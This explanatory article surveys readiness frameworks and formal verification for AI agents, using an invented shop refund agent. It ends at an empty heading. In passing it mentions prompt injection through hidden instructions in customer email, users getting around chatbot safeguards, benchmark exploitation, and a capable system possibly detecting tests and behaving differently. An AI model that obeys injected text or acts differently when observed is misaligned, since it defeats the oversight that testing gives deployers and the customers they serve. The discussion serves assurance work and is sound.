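# Limits of readiness frameworks for AI agents: why they do not claim proof of safety, and what evidence they use instead

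## What a readiness framework for AI agents does

A readiness framework for AI agents is a set of measurements and rules for deciding whether an agent may act on its own, and within what limits. Its users are usually deployers, such as banks, shops or hospitals that have bought or built an agent and must decide whether to give it real work. Researchers, vendors and industry bodies published a number of these frameworks in 2025 and 2026, and several are still drafts. The frameworks collect evidence, assess how much each piece supports, and use the result to set the agent's permissions, but they do not prove that the agent is safe.

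"Agent" here means an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent can pay a shop's customer a refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how an agent runs: it observes its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, observes the result and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Unlike traditional software, an agent often gives different outputs for the same input, because the model draws its output partly at random. It can also misread an instruction in its first step and carry the mistake through to the end without any error message.

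### A refund agent

MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, asked its community what evaluations a decision maker would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund.

In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a week and pays at most $100 per refund. The agent's owner, the manager responsible for it, defines a serious error as paying a refund that the shop's policy forbids. She wants tests to show, at 95% confidence, that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Roughly, that means an agent with a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing the tests.

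At exactly 1 error in 1,000, the shop would pay about one forbidden refund a week, at a cost of up to $100, or about $5,200 a year. Most shops could afford that. But a fault that affects every request, such as a broken link to the policy database, could cost up to $100,000 in a week.

The owner can keep the agent switched off, let it draft refunds that a clerk approves one by one, or grant it bounded autonomy, which is permission to act without prior approval within fixed limits on tools, amounts, cases and time. If she grants autonomy, she also has to decide what would make her revoke it. To make these decisions, she needs a readiness claim, which is an exact statement that the evidence must support. For example, the claim could be that this version of the agent, on this shop's refund requests, pays a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

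An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the claim but be useless, so the owner needs separate evidence that the agent pays the refunds it should.

### The model, the agent scaffold and the test harness

The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The agent scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. The test harness is the software that runs an agent through test cases and scores the results. People easily confuse the three, partly because many authors also call the scaffold a harness. For example, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists "the harness and its policy configuration" among the parts of a deployed agent, where "harness" means the scaffold.

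The distinction matters because a test score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports results from MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks across 25 Mac applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first try in the OpenClaw scaffold, but 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 58.4% with that same basic set-up, so the scaffold also reversed the two models' ranking.

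Much of the gap came from ready-made recipes for common tasks that ship with OpenClaw. On tasks that a recipe covered, OpenClaw with Claude reached 89.4%, against 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it. A buyer can therefore infer rather little from the 73.7% figure about performance on a job without a recipe.

### Why a good benchmark score does not settle the matter

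A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and its main result is usually the share of tasks that the agent solved. That share doesn't show how often the agent would solve the same task again. Given four tries at each MacAgentBench task, the best set-up solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once, but only 58.6% all four times. The lower figure is the relevant one for an agent that handles nearly identical refund requests hundreds of times a week.

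Newer models show the same pattern. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal tasks involving email, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, yet it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across the models, about 10% of the attempts that generally reached the correct result still broke at least one safety criterion, which a count of successes alone would miss.

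*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) splits reliability into twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It found that across 15 models, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* page adds that the reliability gains were moderate in highly structured settings and barely visible in open-ended ones. These findings are not independent, because Arvind Narayanan co-authored both the paper and the leaderboard project behind the page. Refund handling is fairly structured work, so the HAL result is mildly encouraging for the shop.

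McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* that a research benchmark, one built for science or for improving models, can establish that agents are unable to do a task but is weak evidence that they are able. An agent may have succeeded by exploiting a quirk of the benchmark, either by accident or by its developer's design.

Most benchmarks also leave out the controls around the agent. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score does not show whether the agent needs approval before a consequential action, or whether anyone can later trace what it did. A keyword search, though a crude method, flagged only 8 of the paper's 103 collected benchmarks for authorisation and 11 for consequential actions.

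*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) distinguishes an agent's capability, which is what it can do under test, from its readiness, which is whether an organisation can deploy it safely, lawfully and accountably for a defined use. Readiness depends on things like monitoring, ownership and a way to roll back mistakes, so a very capable agent can still be far from ready.

### One framework as a ladder

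McGregor and colleagues wrote their prototype, dated December 2025, for an MLCommons working group. It arranges the questions about an agent as rungs from R0 to R5, which an agent climbs for one task at a time. The last column of the table below applies each rung to the invented refund agent.

| Rung | What the evidence must show | A possible test for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | A research benchmark exists for the task, and agents do well enough on it to suggest that they may be capable | Good scores on a public benchmark of retail returns |
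| R1 Capable | The agent acts correctly in usual circumstances | It pays a plainly valid refund, in the right amount, to the right customer |
| R2 Bounded | It stays within its supported tasks and refuses others | It declines to book a customer's flight |
| R3a Confidential | It protects confidential data | It gives a caller nothing about another customer's order |
| R3b Controlled | It obtains explicit consent before high-consequence actions, and the user can interrupt, change or veto what it does | It asks before cancelling the rest of an order, and stops when told to |
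| R3c Robust | It acts correctly in unusual circumstances and copes with exceptions and uncertainty | The payment system times out halfway, and it pays once rather than twice |
| R4 Secure | It resists attackers, and attackers cannot use it against others | It ignores a hidden instruction in a customer's email to approve the refund |
| R5 Reliable | It explains its actions, keeps to its declared interests, ignores irrelevant matter, behaves predictably and weighs risk against benefit | It treats two identical requests alike and names the policy rule that it applied |

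The rungs are ordered mostly to save money. Good tests for a specific task are expensive, so the working group plans to build the tests for a rung only once some agent has passed the rung before. Whether an agent keeps secrets doesn't matter if it can't do the job. The three parts of R3 can run in parallel. Security comes late because an agent that fails on boundaries, confidentiality or robustness will seldom withstand an attacker.

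MLCommons uses made-up agents and scores for stocking a convenience store to illustrate how an agent moves up the rungs. One agent, InventoryAI, scores 95% at R0 but 54% at R1, which makes it ineligible for any further rung. In the example, its makers had tuned it to the research benchmark. A better agent, BodegaBot, passes R1 with 90% and R2 with 95%, then scores 23% on robustness and advances no further. In the prototype, the move from R0 to R1 depends on a qualitative judgement.

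The real results are much lower on the scale. For retail order management, the task nearest to the refund agent's, McGregor and colleagues used a benchmark with a simulated shop of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which the agent must follow rules such as one return per order. They checked whether agents could pass four runs in a row and judged that none did well enough to justify building an R1 test. Among the four tasks they examined, agents may have come close only in running a vending machine business. These findings date from late 2025 and may well not hold for newer agents.

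The order of the rungs is a poor guide to which evidence the refund agent's owner needs first. Some customers will lie to the agent on its first day, so she needs R4 evidence before launch, even if MLCommons doesn't produce a benchmark for it until much later. In McGregor and colleagues' scheme, the benchmark only narrows the list of candidates, and the deployer still has to test the remaining ones against its own risks.

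### The evidence, and who gathers it

Test results are counts of how often the agent succeeded and failed when a test harness ran it through a set of cases. In an audit, someone who did not build the agent examines the agent, its records or its owner's claims. A drill is a rehearsed failure used to measure whether people and systems notice, stop and undo it. For example, Hsu and colleagues suggest adding harmless but wrong proposals to a human approver's queue to see how many the approver catches.

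Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have similar safety frameworks. They test a model before release, decide in advance which results call for stronger safeguards or a delay, and test again when the model changes. But their frameworks mainly cover the model itself and extreme harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The owner of the refund agent has a narrower worry about her own refund policy, which the laboratory has never seen.

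Hsu and colleagues treat the developer's evaluation as upstream evidence. A strong result can reduce what the deployer still has to demonstrate, but they don't accept it as a substitute for the deployer's own evidence, because the developer chose the test conditions while the deployer chose the tools, credentials and settings. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than in an isolated test environment with read-only access. They therefore attach their claim to a specific deployment: one model version in a particular scaffold, with listed tools and permissions and a named owner, at a given time. When the vendor ships a new model version, the bank in their example suspends the claim until it has retested the agent.

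Deployers' frameworks also differ on how serious a given job is. McGregor and colleagues count agents that process shop returns among the low-stakes cases, where the company can reverse an action or compensate the customer. Hsu and colleagues, writing for banks, class executing a payment as irreversible. The refund agent arguably fits both descriptions. The shop will struggle to recover money it has paid out, but the $100 cap keeps each loss small.

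### What the frameworks disclaim

Readiness frameworks are fairly open about their limits. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) proposes recurring checks for agents that office workers build without engineering training. "The goal is not to prove full semantic correctness of open-ended agents," the paper states, which would mean showing that every answer and action will be right. The checks are meant to catch failures early, while someone can still repair the damage. The paper repeats the disclaimer for its prototype auditor, which was told to report a property as unknown when it lacks the evidence to judge.

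The ProofAgent Index combines several kinds of evidence into one readiness score. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index, and so has more reason than most to oversell it, but he warns that it "should not be interpreted as a claim that an agent will never fail". A high score means the agent met the measured requirements, within the scope and evidence that the assessors examined.

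Hsu and colleagues even prescribe the wording of claims. A deployer that has tested its own agent may claim "no critical control failure under the conditions we tested", and must add that no independent party has checked the result. Naik and colleagues treat any level they award as a lower bound given the evidence. When they tried their model on 30 public agents, they left 12 without a level because their judges had not seen the necessary files.

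Huo and colleagues promise "risk-free" deployment in the title of their article, but in the text they report that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent's test suite is sufficient, and that practitioners instead use their judgement on each project.

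## Why readiness frameworks do not claim a proof of safety

A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of a system always satisfies a written specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Engineers have such proofs for some software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers checked mathematically against a specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. With a proof of that kind for the refund agent, the owner would know that the agent never pays a forbidden refund, and she would not need a statistical claim about 1 case in 1,000.

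*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three things that someone attempting a proof must supply: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. A program called a verifier then checks whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. For the refund agent, all three are hard to supply: the system is the AI model and its scaffold, the environment is mainly the shop's customers, and the property is that the agent never pays a refund that the policy forbids.

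Any proof would also be conditional. Russell and colleagues explain that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements". A verified agent can still do damage if an assumption is false or the requirement was wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it can meet the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

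### Defining a forbidden refund

Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund of up to $100 if the item arrived damaged and the customer reported it within 30 days. The amount and the deadline are easy to write in a formal language, but "damaged" is much harder. Whoever wrote the policy probably never decided whether a scratch on the underside of a table counts, and two experienced clerks might well disagree. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with "harm", which is vague and has disputed edge cases.

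A sharper definition would not be enough, because the policy concerns a lamp in a customer's home, while the agent receives only a message and perhaps a photo. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, one can verify only statements about a system's inputs and outputs. "The agent refuses any request without an order number" is such a statement, but "The agent pays only for damaged lamps" is not, because its truth also depends on the condition of the lamp.

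The owner could substitute something the agent can observe, such as "the customer attached a photo that shows damage". Such a proxy may track what the owner cares about in normal conditions but stop tracking it once someone optimises for the proxy, a pattern called Goodhart's law. Here the customers would do much of the optimising, by sending a lot of photos once they learn that a photo is enough.

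Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. For a self-driving car, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is a precise requirement, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The refund agent also has precise requirements, such as never paying more than $100 and never paying twice for one order, and the software around the model can enforce some of them. But an agent that pays $60 for an undamaged lamp satisfies both requirements while making the error the owner is worried about.

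She also can't prove that she has chosen the right specification. Russell and colleagues note that "desirable" has no formal definition, so she has nothing to check the specification against. They say programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code.

### Modelling the customers

Formal verification has succeeded mainly with systems such as device drivers, which have a well-defined interface to their environment. Engineers can assume the environment can do anything the interface permits, even things that never happen in reality. This is safe because a property that holds for all those behaviours also holds for the real ones. Seshia and colleagues argue that this approach fails when the environment is rush-hour traffic or includes people. Either nobody can list the relevant variables, or the verifier reports so many unrealistic violations that its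 output is useless.

This problem is severe for the refund agent. If customers may send any text and any photo, the verifier will soon find a counterexample, such as a flawless forged photo of a broken lamp. A human clerk would pay that refund too. If the owner instead assumes that customers are honest, she may get a proof, but it stops applying once a customer lies. A useful assumption would have to specify what dishonest customers can fake, which changes with every new image generator.

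Seshia and colleagues suggest designing systems that identify the assumptions they depend on and monitor them while running. That could work for an assumption like "the delivery database is up to date", but it is hard to see how the agent would monitor a customer's honesty.

Free text also allows too many possible messages to test them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that must cover every text up to a given length and can only observe the model's answers. In the worst case, it must try essentially every text, because the model might fail on the one it skipped. Suppose the model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a computer can test a billion messages a second. Testing all three-token messages would take about 12 days, and all four-token messages more than 3,000 years, while a complaint about a lamp might run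 to 100 tokens.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes restricting the inputs to a set with a compact formal description, such as the possible entries in a web form with drop-down menus. But a shop that could limit its customers to such a form would have less need for an AI agent.

### What verifiers can do with neural networks

A verifier can avoid trying every input by analysing the arithmetic inside the neural network. In many networks, each unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is clear which of the two each unit does, the rest of the arithmetic is linear and fairly easy to analyse. But a network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

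Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that quickly finds solutions in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

One can see the difficulty by turning a problem from this family into a network, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. The problem, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A simple version of the construction goes as follows:

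- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of true and false.
- The network's main output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for true-or-false inputs it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.
- An extra output excludes in-between values such as 0.5. It adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

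Some input makes the main output at least 1 and the extra output at most 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and many individual cases are manageable. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools solved all 100 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables. The tools have also improved a lot. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts to verify it took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 questions about it with a limit of about two minutes per question.

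The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, did on four of the competition's benchmarks. A question counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Property to check | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around one sentence gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable across ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
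| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image leave its label unchanged | 129 of 200 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The obstacle in the image appears at about the requested distance | 21 of 21 |

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at roughly 10 million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or return bounds too loose to use, and describes all current large language models as effectively unverifiable. The last row of the table suggests that this limit is less strict for some networks. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a narrow range. In the image classifiers, 3,072 inputs vary, and the tool did poorly on much smaller networks. (The tool's developers, who proposed this benchmark, had also removed the easiest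 images.) A language model doesn't have the advantage of few varying inputs, because every token of a customer's message is an input.

Language models are also transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic than plain ReLU networks. The competition had a separate benchmark of two image transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had cut the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The largest network of any kind in the competition had 138 million parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times as large.

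The sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent's work. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the tiny network that labels those numbers, so even here the proof leaves out the part of the system that reads the text. The verifier found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

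Verifiers also make mistakes. After allowing for small rounding differences, Kaulen and colleagues marked at least two results from each of five of the seven tools as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and none from α,β-CROWN. One tool had 437 such results, but it relies on sampling, and its developer does not claim that its "safe" verdicts are sound.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

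Faster computers and better methods might shift the limits described so far. The theory of computation also contains limits that no computer can overcome, but these do not rule out every proof that an AI system is safe, although people sometimes cite them as if they did.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written and some programs have it while others don't. "Never pays a forbidden refund" is such a property.

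If a perfect checker existed, it could determine whether any program ever pays a forbidden refund. Given any program P and an input to it, a programmer could write a refund program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then pays a forbidden refund. This program pays if and only if P stops, so the checker could also be used to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The general proof works the same way for other properties.

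The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but it allows a proof about one program. For example, anyone can prove from a line of code that a refund program never pays a forbidden refund if it rejects every request. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". In practice, the theorem hardly affects the refund agent, because an agent with limits on its input length and number of steps is a finite system that always stops. In principle, someone could check such an agent by running every case, but there are far too many cases.

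In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. But he deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he grants that one can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The refund agent is somewhere between the two, and his argument doesn't settle whether humans can control it.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that there is a limit to what can be proved about individual decisions. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of around a million bits. Hasan encodes each decision as a string that contains the input,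 the output and the policy, and the string counts as compliant if the output complies with the policy. Hasan shows that if a fixed share of all strings of a given length are compliant, some of those must be very complex, because there are not enough short programs to print them all.

His theorem applies to any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

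Suppose the proof system could prove, for some x, that printing x takes a program of more than n bits, where n is one million. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form, and print the x in it. This program only has to contain the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the rules take 50,000 bits, a program of roughly 50,020 bits prints x, which contradicts the proof that printing x takes more than a million bits.

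The contradiction in this argument comes entirely from the statement about complexity, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that proof systems cannot prove such statements beyond some threshold. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the system can prove P(x) without the statement about complexity. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity does not follow. For example, if the policy is "pay at most $100", a simple program can prove that any compliant record complies by reading the amount, however long and random the customer's message is. The theorem does rule out a proof that a very complex decision is both compliant and very complex, but a shop only needs to prove that the decision is compliant.

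Hasan's practical advice still holds despite the objection. He recommends that a system attach a proof to each decision for a separate program to check, instead of relying on one verifier to characterise all valid behaviour in advance. The refund agent could do this for the exact parts of the policy, such as the deadline, but it still could not prove that the lamp was broken.

### The case for guaranteed safety

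Dalrymple and colleagues accept most of these difficulties and still think that AI developers should aim for guarantees. Their co-authors include Seshia, Russell and Tegmark, who had described several of the obstacles themselves, so the disagreement is mainly about how far research can get. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

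- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The guarantee need not be absolute. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts.

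They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. A standardised set of tests is at level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier works through the possible cases and can report how much it has not yet covered. The refund agent's owner plans to test a sample of cases, which would probably be level 2 or 3.

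They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare current AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. After engineers developed a deeper theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Missed failures are a serious concern for the refund agent, because a fraudster needs only one trick that the testers didn't think of.

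One objection is that the world is too complex for an accurate world model. One of the three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps still holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the refund agent's world model were wrong in at most 1 case in 10,000, a proof that the agent pays no forbidden refunds would hold for a week of 1,000 requests with a probability of at least 90%. But someone has to establish the figure of 1 in 10,000, and for human customers the only obvious way is to collect cases and count how often the model is wrong, so the guarantee would still depend on statistical evidence.

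They also reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This may be right about a superintelligence, but it doesn't help with a refund agent, which can lose money without an accurate model. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Tests depend on assumptions too, especially that future customers will resemble the ones in the test cases.

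They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model could instead allow for a set of possible behaviours, with the verifier checking each one. Seshia and colleagues had criticised this same approach for producing too many false alarms, and its value depends on how narrow the set can be.

Dalrymple and colleagues also summarise a more ambitious 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. It would start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips, with proofs based on physics, and build up to larger systems whose proofs rest on those of their parts. Where possible, developers would replace a neural network with ordinary code that does the same job, because such code is much easier to verify. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code, so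 people could trust a proof that an AI found without trusting the AI.

The proposal's near-term examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. These have fairly precise specifications, unlike a refund for a damaged lamp. Even a perfect theory of physics would leave out facts about the starting situation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on details of human cells. Whether a lamp was already broken when it arrived is another such fact.

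Both proposals predict that AI will make verification much less work by automating the search for proofs. That seems plausible, but it would mainly improve the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI could also help with specifications, for instance by finding cases that two candidate specifications treat differently. This might be quite useful for a refund policy, because the shop would learn about the scratched table case before a customer raised it, though it would still have to decide whether to pay for the table.

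The 2025 verification competition, held a year after Dalrymple and colleagues published their paper, gives some idea of how far verification still has to go. The tools handled small networks and properties that had already been specified exactly. The rules didn't require them to output a proof that others could check when they declared that a property held. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal.

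The two camps also have different systems in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to aircraft and nuclear power plants, and want developers to bear the burden of proof above certain risk thresholds. An agent that can lose $100 at a time is far below any such threshold. Its owner can accept a small error rate if she knows roughly what it is.

### A proof covers one version

Even if the owner obtained a proof, it would cover only one version of the agent, one policy and one set of assumptions about customers. If the vendor updates the model or an employee edits its instructions, the proof no longer applies to the system she runs. Cutting the deadline for reporting damage from 30 days to 14 would change the specification, and a new kind of fraud could break the assumptions about customers. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification of a learning system must either account for its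 future changes or continue while the system runs.

Even the same version of a network may behave differently on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input produce different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample on one machine was no longer one on another. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes that a proof applies to the network before a compiler translates it for a particular machine, and that a malicious compiler can put back a fault the proof had ruled out.

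Test results go out of date for the same reasons, so deployers have to rerun the tests after a change, but this is comparatively quick. The owner could probably rerun a few thousand refund cases overnight, whereas verifying a single property of even a modest network can take several days. If her vendor released a new model every few months, she would often still be waiting for a proof about the previous one.

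## Which parts around the agent can be proved

An agent's scaffold is ordinary code and usually far smaller than the model. It approves or rejects each refund the model proposes before anything reaches the payment system. The owner can therefore ask for a proof of what the scaffold lets through and leave the model unproved. The proof would still hold for a new model version because it assumes nothing about the model.

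Moon and Varshney (2026) develop a general version of this idea in *Containment Verification*. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the cause.

### A proof for every possible output

Moon and Varshney assume that the scaffold accepts only typed actions, which come from a fixed list and have fields to fill in, such as Refund(order, amount). They model the scaffold in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the AI model as a procedure that may return any typed action. The verifier must show that the scaffold keeps to the policy for every such action. The proof therefore holds even if the real model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

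The verifier doesn't have to try the actions one at a time. A line of code that rejects any amount above $100 treats $101 and $1 million alike. For the refund agent, the scaffold could keep a list of refunded orders, which starts empty, and handle each proposal like this:

1. If the amount is above $100 or the order is on the list, pay nothing.
2. Otherwise, add the order to the list and then pay.

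We can prove by induction that no payment ever exceeds $100 and no order is ever paid twice. Both are true before the first proposal, because the scaffold has paid nothing. Now suppose both are true after some number of proposals, and that every order paid so far is on the list. If the scaffold rejects the next proposal, nothing changes. If it pays, the amount is at most $100, and the order was not on the list, so that order had received no earlier payment. Both statements are still true, and the newly paid order is now on the list too. They therefore hold after any number of proposals, and the proof does not depend on the customer's message or the model's reasons.

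Real scaffolds are more complicated, so Moon and Varshney use both a simple abstract machine that describes safe behaviour and a more detailed model of the scaffold. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state s before a step, the model's action a, the effect e on the outside world and the state s′ afterwards. For example, if the effect is a payment, the amount must be at most $100 and the order must not be on the list in s.

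The detailed machine "refines" the abstract one if they start in matching states, every detailed step has a matching abstract step with the same action, and the detailed step satisfies the scaffold's policy whenever the matching abstract step satisfies its own. The theorem is that if the abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, and the detailed machine refines it, then every step of the detailed machine satisfies the scaffold's policy, whichever AI model chooses the actions.

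For the theorem to apply to a deployed agent, every effect the agent can have on the outside world must also pass through the typed actions. If the refund agent had the password to the shop's online banking, the theorem would not cover what the agent did there. A checker like the one in *Agentproof* (2026) can search the diagram of an agent's workflow for paths that reach a sensitive tool without the required human review, but it can't find a path that the diagram omits.

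### What Moon and Varshney verified

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents, with four kinds of action. Its policy requires the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and stop after a fixed number of steps. They tried two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

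According to Moon and Varshney, this is the first verification of its kind for an agent framework. It is small, and nobody yet knows how well the method works for a production framework with dozens of action types. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of them is "run any command on this computer", a rule about typed actions restricts very little.

### What the theorem leaves out

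The theorem is about a mathematical machine, and Moon and Varshney have no proof that the Python program the shop runs matches it. The Dafny compiler produces that program from verified code, and they tested it with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions. The machine also leaves out concurrency (several things happening at once), hardware faults, and side channels (indirect leaks, such as the time a computation takes).

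Concurrency is probably the most serious omission for the refund agent. If two copies of the scaffold receive requests about the same order at the same moment, both can check the list, fail to find the order, and pay. The induction above is still correct, but it covers only one proposal at a time. The owner could use a database that lets only one copy at a time update an order's record, but she would then be relying on the database.

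A payment that times out causes a similar problem, because the scaffold can't determine whether the money went out. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) handles this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it if the outcome is unknown. With that rule, the agent won't pay anyone twice, but a customer whose payment failed may have to wait for a clerk to investigate.

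A safety condition can also be true only because it never applies. "Every recorded refund is at most $100" is true of a scaffold that records no refunds. This happened with Moon and Varshney's document agent, whose specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule that every recorded tool call is on the approved list was then trivially true, and nothing in the specification limited which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had built to catch bad specifications. The owner of the refund agent can catch a crude case of this by checking whether the scaffold refuses a $101 refund.

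### What the seL4 proof rests on

The proof of seL4, the operating-system core, has a much longer record. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest. The project has since extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, where it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code as assumed correct. The proofs also assume that devices such as disk controllers don't overwrite seL4's memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

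The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own product, but it includes unfavorable findings, which suggest that the remaining faults are mostly in what a proof assumes. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to check that the specification describes what they intended.

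Moon and Varshney compare what their proof leaves out to seL4's exclusion of hardware faults. The comparison is fair for hardware, but their proof depends on much more that nobody has proved, including the Dafny compiler, Python and the operating system. They recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if one of these fails.

### Sorting the refund agent's requirements

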